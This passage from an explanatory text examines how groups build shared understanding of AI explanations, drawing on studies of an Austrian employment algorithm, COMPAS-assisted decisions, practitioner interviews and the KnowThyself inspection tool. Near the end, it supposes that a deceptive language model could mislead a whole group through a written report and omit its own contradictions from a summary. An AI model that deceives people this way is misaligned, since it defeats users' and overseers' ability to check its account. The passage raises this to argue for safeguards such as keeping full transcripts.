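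Then somebody sends in a photograph of a wolf with a radio collar. The first colleague expects the network to classify it as a wolf and the second expects a husky, so at least one of them has misunderstood the network. The heatmap doesn't show who is right because it covers both the face and the collar. They could test this by painting out the collar in the original photograph and running the network again, but they had no reason to while they thought they agreed. If each had written down a prediction for a collared wolf at the start, they would have found the disagreement immediately.

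### Common ground and shared mental models

The psychologist Herbert Clark uses the term "common ground" for what people know or believe together, and know that they do. On Clark and Brennan's account, people add to it when one person presents something and the others accept it by giving evidence that they have understood. Showing a heatmap is only the presentation. "Looks right to me" is weak evidence of understanding, because two colleagues could both say it sincerely while interpreting the map differently. They give much better evidence when they explain the map in their own words or predict the next case.

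The colleagues' approval of the heatmap may be enough evidence to decide whether to test the network further, but it isn't enough to start using the network to count wolves in a nature reserve where rangers have fitted radio collars.

Research on teams has a related idea, the shared mental model. A mental model is the internal picture someone uses to reason about a thing, such as a loan officer's idea of how the bank's network treats debt. Team members share a mental model when their pictures are similar enough that they expect the same things and can coordinate their work. Kim and colleagues cite this research and argue that people and machines also need models of each other to work together well.

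Shared mental models and common ground are different parts of shared understanding. The two officers who each privately worked out the loan formula had matching mental models but no common ground. The colleagues with the husky photograph think they have common ground, but their mental models conflict. A group can have both and still be wrong about the network, so someone has to check the group's expectations against what the network does.

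### Eight groups and an employment algorithm

In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) watched groups use explanations. Their 43 participants had no technical knowledge of machine learning; 31 worked in eight groups of three to five people, and 12 worked alone. All learned about an algorithm developed for Austria's public employment agency to score job-seekers' chances of finding work from features such as age, education and nationality. The agency put it on hold in 2021 because of privacy objections and never used it.

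The explanations were 36 questions with short answers, each on its own sheet of paper. They covered the algorithm's data, its workings, how staff would use it, and its political and social context. Participants began with a few basic sheets and could ask for more. They then answered four factual questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald, such as whether he could appeal the decision. Each group also had to decide whether the agency should use the algorithm.

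Groups often worked through the sheets together. In one group, a participant read out the question of whether Harald could change the data stored about him. A second went through Harald's features one by one, and the first then asked what "change" meant. Clark and Brennan describe this kind of checking. In another group, someone pointed out a sheet showing that the algorithm gave a woman with a degree a 30% chance of employment and a man with only compulsory schooling a 52% chance. The others began to discuss whether that made sense.

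People who took part alone did better on the factual questions, but they also differed from the group members in other ways. The averages below come from the individual scores that Schmude and colleagues report.

| | Alone (12 people) | In groups (31 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers, out of 4 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Calculated Harald's exact score | Often | Never |
| Time for the questions | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
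| University education | 11 of 12 | About half |

In one group, whose members knew and trusted one another, all five people got everything right. Members of the other seven groups averaged 1.8 correct answers, close to the 1.7 expected from random guessing. The extra time and education could explain part of the difference between people alone and people in groups. Schmude and colleagues also think people working alone could concentrate better, and several of them read whole categories of sheets in one go. These participants often said they missed hearing other people's views.

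When Schmude and colleagues conclude that explanations helped groups create shared understanding, they mean that the explanations helped members do things such as find information together and compare interpretations. They don't mean that members ended up with compatible and accurate expectations, which the scores suggest was rare. In seven of the eight groups, members had different numbers of correct answers, so they must have disagreed on at least one factual question even after sitting together with the same sheets.

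A group can also agree on whether to use the algorithm without sharing an understanding. In one group of four retired volunteers, three had been against using it, but the group decided in favour. One voted yes "not because I've changed my mind, but because I want an overall solution". Another voted yes while leaning towards no. This group had concentrated on the sheets about data and paid little attention to how the algorithm weighted people's features.

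In a different group, one member who had supported the algorithm turned against it after seeing from those weights that it favoured men and counted care duties only for women. Two others also switched from yes to no. The explanation gave people something specific to argue from, although Schmude and colleagues point out that the first member was very influential and might have been just as persuasive on the other side.

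Participants also voted anonymously after the group decision. In five of the eight groups, at least one person voted against the group's decision. One group of five job-seekers decided against the algorithm, but three of them then voted for it. These votes are a reason not to treat a group's decision as evidence of what its members think. They don't prove that anyone misunderstood the algorithm, because people can understand it in the same way and still disagree about whether to use it.

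In both groups of job-seekers, some people gave up on the explanations. One person said they were too stupid for the explanations, and nobody in the group helped. Another group got perfect scores with the same 36 sheets that left one group silent. In the 2026 journal version of the study, Schmude and colleagues emphasise how heavily groups rely on social dynamics to make sense of explanations.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to the artifacts in the earlier sections, because the sheets were mostly text about a whole system, including its purpose and the people responsible for it. Some used feature importance or counterfactuals, but no group had to interpret a saliency map, a ranking of training examples or a probe score. Every group also had the sheets, so the effect of the explanations can't be separated from the effect of talking.

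### Groups that decide with an AI

Chiang, Lu and colleagues ran a larger, randomised experiment for *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023). Participants saw each defendant's profile and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment algorithm that American courts have used, then predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. The analysis covered 93 people who worked alone and 233 who worked in groups of three. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

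Groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. In the chat logs, some people used its prediction as the starting point for their own, and some groups used it to break a tie, which may explain the difference. Breaking a tie this way lets a group agree without anyone having to understand the algorithm. Groups whose members had more varied ways of judging the defendants relied on it less, but their decisions were no more accurate.

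Chiang and colleagues measured understanding by asking each person how much each of eight features, such as age and number of previous crimes, influenced the algorithm's predictions. They compared the answers with how strongly each feature correlated with those predictions. People who had worked in groups did not understand the algorithm significantly better than people who had worked alone. This measure compares each person's answers with the algorithm's behavior, so it doesn't show whether the three members of a group came to understand the algorithm in the same way.

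The groups saw only predictions, and explanations might not have made them more careful. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment in which individuals worked with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved their decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so the explanations did not noticeably help overall. The researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. If discussion and explanations both increase reliance, a group shown a heatmap could be even more likely to accept a wrong answer.

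Naiseh, Webb and colleagues (2024) note in *XAI for Group-AI Interaction* that most research on explanations concerns one user at a time. They have no data of their own, but they describe several ways a group might go wrong. For example, people tend to give everyone's opinion equal weight even when one person knows much more, so the majority could easily outweigh the few people who read a plot correctly, like the small minority in Kaur and colleagues' survey. An explanation that contradicts some members could also cause conflict. The remedies they suggest include appointing a devil's advocate to look for flaws in the explanation.

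No experiment seems to have given some groups a heatmap and other groups none, then measured shared understanding. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Before and after a group discussion, each member could privately predict the model's output for several new inputs and guess what the other members will predict. The predictions would show whether people's expectations were accurate and compatible, and the guesses would show whether they knew they agreed.

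### Explanations at work

In companies, people with different jobs often need to understand the same model. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found three roles:

- Builders develop the model and connect it to the company's data.
- Breakers test it against what they know. They include doctors, business analysts, product managers and auditors.
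- Consumers use its output to make decisions, like the loan officers in the worked example.

The interviewees described interpretability as something people work out together throughout a model's life. One engineer said it "is about communication between people, not necessarily just about person and model". A doctor who builds hospital models described meetings about every three weeks where colleagues say what is good and what could be better. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors write a document together before the model exists, explaining what each feature means and why using it doesn't break the law.

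A data scientist in finance gave internal auditors plots and other information so that the auditors could explain the model to the people above them. The auditors came to trust the data scientist's work and allowed more freedom in the choice of models. That trust was valuable to the company, but it isn't the same as shared understanding, since an auditor can trust a colleague without being able to predict what the model will do. A few interviewees suggested that including an explanation was enough to reassure people, because it showed that somebody had been careful.

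An explanation that suits one role may not suit another. One data scientist found that the most important features were usually banal, and that the interesting ones started at about fifth place. Another learned that a list of the top ten features didn't help doctors at all. The doctors wanted the five things they always look at, and it took several discussions to find out which ones they could act on. In a bank, sales representatives were often even more eager than customers to know why the model had refused a loan, because they wanted to get it approved.

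Hong and colleagues conclude that much of this work consists of comparing mental models. When a model surprises a domain expert, the builder has to judge whether the model or the expert is wrong. One interviewee described clients' "superstitions", beliefs about their business that turn out to be false. A heatmap can start such a comparison by showing that the model relies on something the expert didn't expect, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

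These interviews are good evidence that people share and discuss explanations, but much weaker evidence that they end up with the same understanding, because the researchers neither observed the meetings nor tested anyone's predictions. Most of the interviewees were data scientists, so we mainly have the builders' account of what auditors and doctors thought. The interviews also predate today's conversational assistants. In later interviews by Krishna and colleagues, data scientists described no standard way of settling conflicts between explanations, which suggests that better tools had not solved the problem by 2022.

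### A fixed artifact or a conversation?

A fixed artifact lets outsiders check an explanation. If the bank stores the coloured form with its method, baseline and model version, a regulator can repeat the calculation two years later and dispute the result. People in a meeting can also point at the same field and know they are talking about the same thing, as the group did with the sheet about the two job-seekers. Even if the artifact is wrong, people can find its mistakes and show them to one another because it stays the same.

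The disadvantage is that a form can't answer questions. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) argue in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* that a static explanation can't suit people with different backgrounds and levels of understanding. An officer who wonders whether the red on the debt field applies to every customer needs someone or something to ask. A user-experience researcher interviewed by Hong and colleagues wanted interpretability to let people question a model and ask what it would do in a given situation.

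An explanation that adapts to each person leaves people with less in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even experts who went to the same school and work on the same project will prefer different ways of understanding a subject. Language models add to this variation because a small change in a question can change the meaning of the answer. Ten loan officers who each talk to the bank's model may all understand it better but struggle to compare what they have learned.

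A group could avoid some of this by holding one conversation with the model together. Everyone would hear the same answers, and one officer's question might expose another's mistake. Other people could also inspect the fixed transcript. But the transcript would be long, and the explanation would fit whoever had asked the most questions.

### A written report at the end

Kim and colleagues propose that the model summarise the conversation in a report, to combine the advantages of both. They compare the report to meeting notes, which people use to double-check what they understood and to align their expectations. People could also ask the model to revise the report until they are satisfied. Kim and colleagues admit that writing such a report isn't trivial, but point out that language models have become much better at summarising.

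A report of this kind would give everyone the same text, but it would differ from a heatmap, which an analyst computes from the model by a method that others can repeat. The report would contain the model's own statements about itself, which could be false even if the report summarised them well. Ten separate conversations would also produce ten reports, which might emphasise different things or contradict one another.

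The report would be more useful if it included predictions that anyone could test. Suppose the bank's model writes, "I refuse applicants whose debt is more than half their income." An auditor can enter an income of 60 with a debt of 28, then with a debt of 32, and see whether the model approves the first application and refuses the second. The auditor couldn't test a sentence such as "I weigh each applicant's circumstances carefully."

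The proposal also relies on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to learn from them. If a model were deceptive, everyone in the group would still read the same words, which is the uniformity Kim and colleagues attribute to artifacts, and the report could mislead them all at once.

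They do see one advantage in a long conversation with a model that might be deceptive, which is that a false story is difficult to keep up over many questions, so the model may contradict itself. A model that was hiding something could leave these contradictions out of a summary. Anyone who relies on a summary should therefore also keep the full transcript, and ideally have someone who wasn't in the conversation compare the two.

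### Conversation with inspection tools

People can ask a second system to inspect a model instead of asking the model to explain itself. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat program that does this. The user uploads a language model and asks a question in ordinary English. A separate language model rewords the question, and a search program chooses the tool that best matches it. The tool examines the uploaded model, and the separate language model explains the result.

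The program has four tools. Two display the model's internals, including its attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier word when it processes a new one. A third measures toxic or biased output, and the fourth looks up relevant research papers. For example, a user can ask how the model treats the word "she" in a sentence and get an interactive picture of its attention and a written explanation. If the user then asks whether the model shows gender bias, the program switches to the tool that measures bias.

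This arrangement depends less on the examined model's cooperation, because the pictures and scores come from measurements. It still depends on the separate language model, which could misdescribe an accurate picture. The program also doesn't fully match Kim and colleagues' idea of agentic interpretability, since the examined model doesn't teach anyone and the program doesn't track what the user understands. Prasai and colleagues demonstrate it with two example questions and report no user study, so whether it helps anyone understand a model, alone or in a group, is untested.

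The most promising feature for groups is that a conversation can produce a picture that people can share and question further. But the program sometimes makes choices that the user doesn't see. If the user asks about "she" without giving a sentence, the separate language model generates one, such as "Maria went to the library because she needed a book." Two colleagues who ask the same question could get different sentences and so different pictures. To compare their results, they would have to save the sentence, the tool and its settings with the picture.
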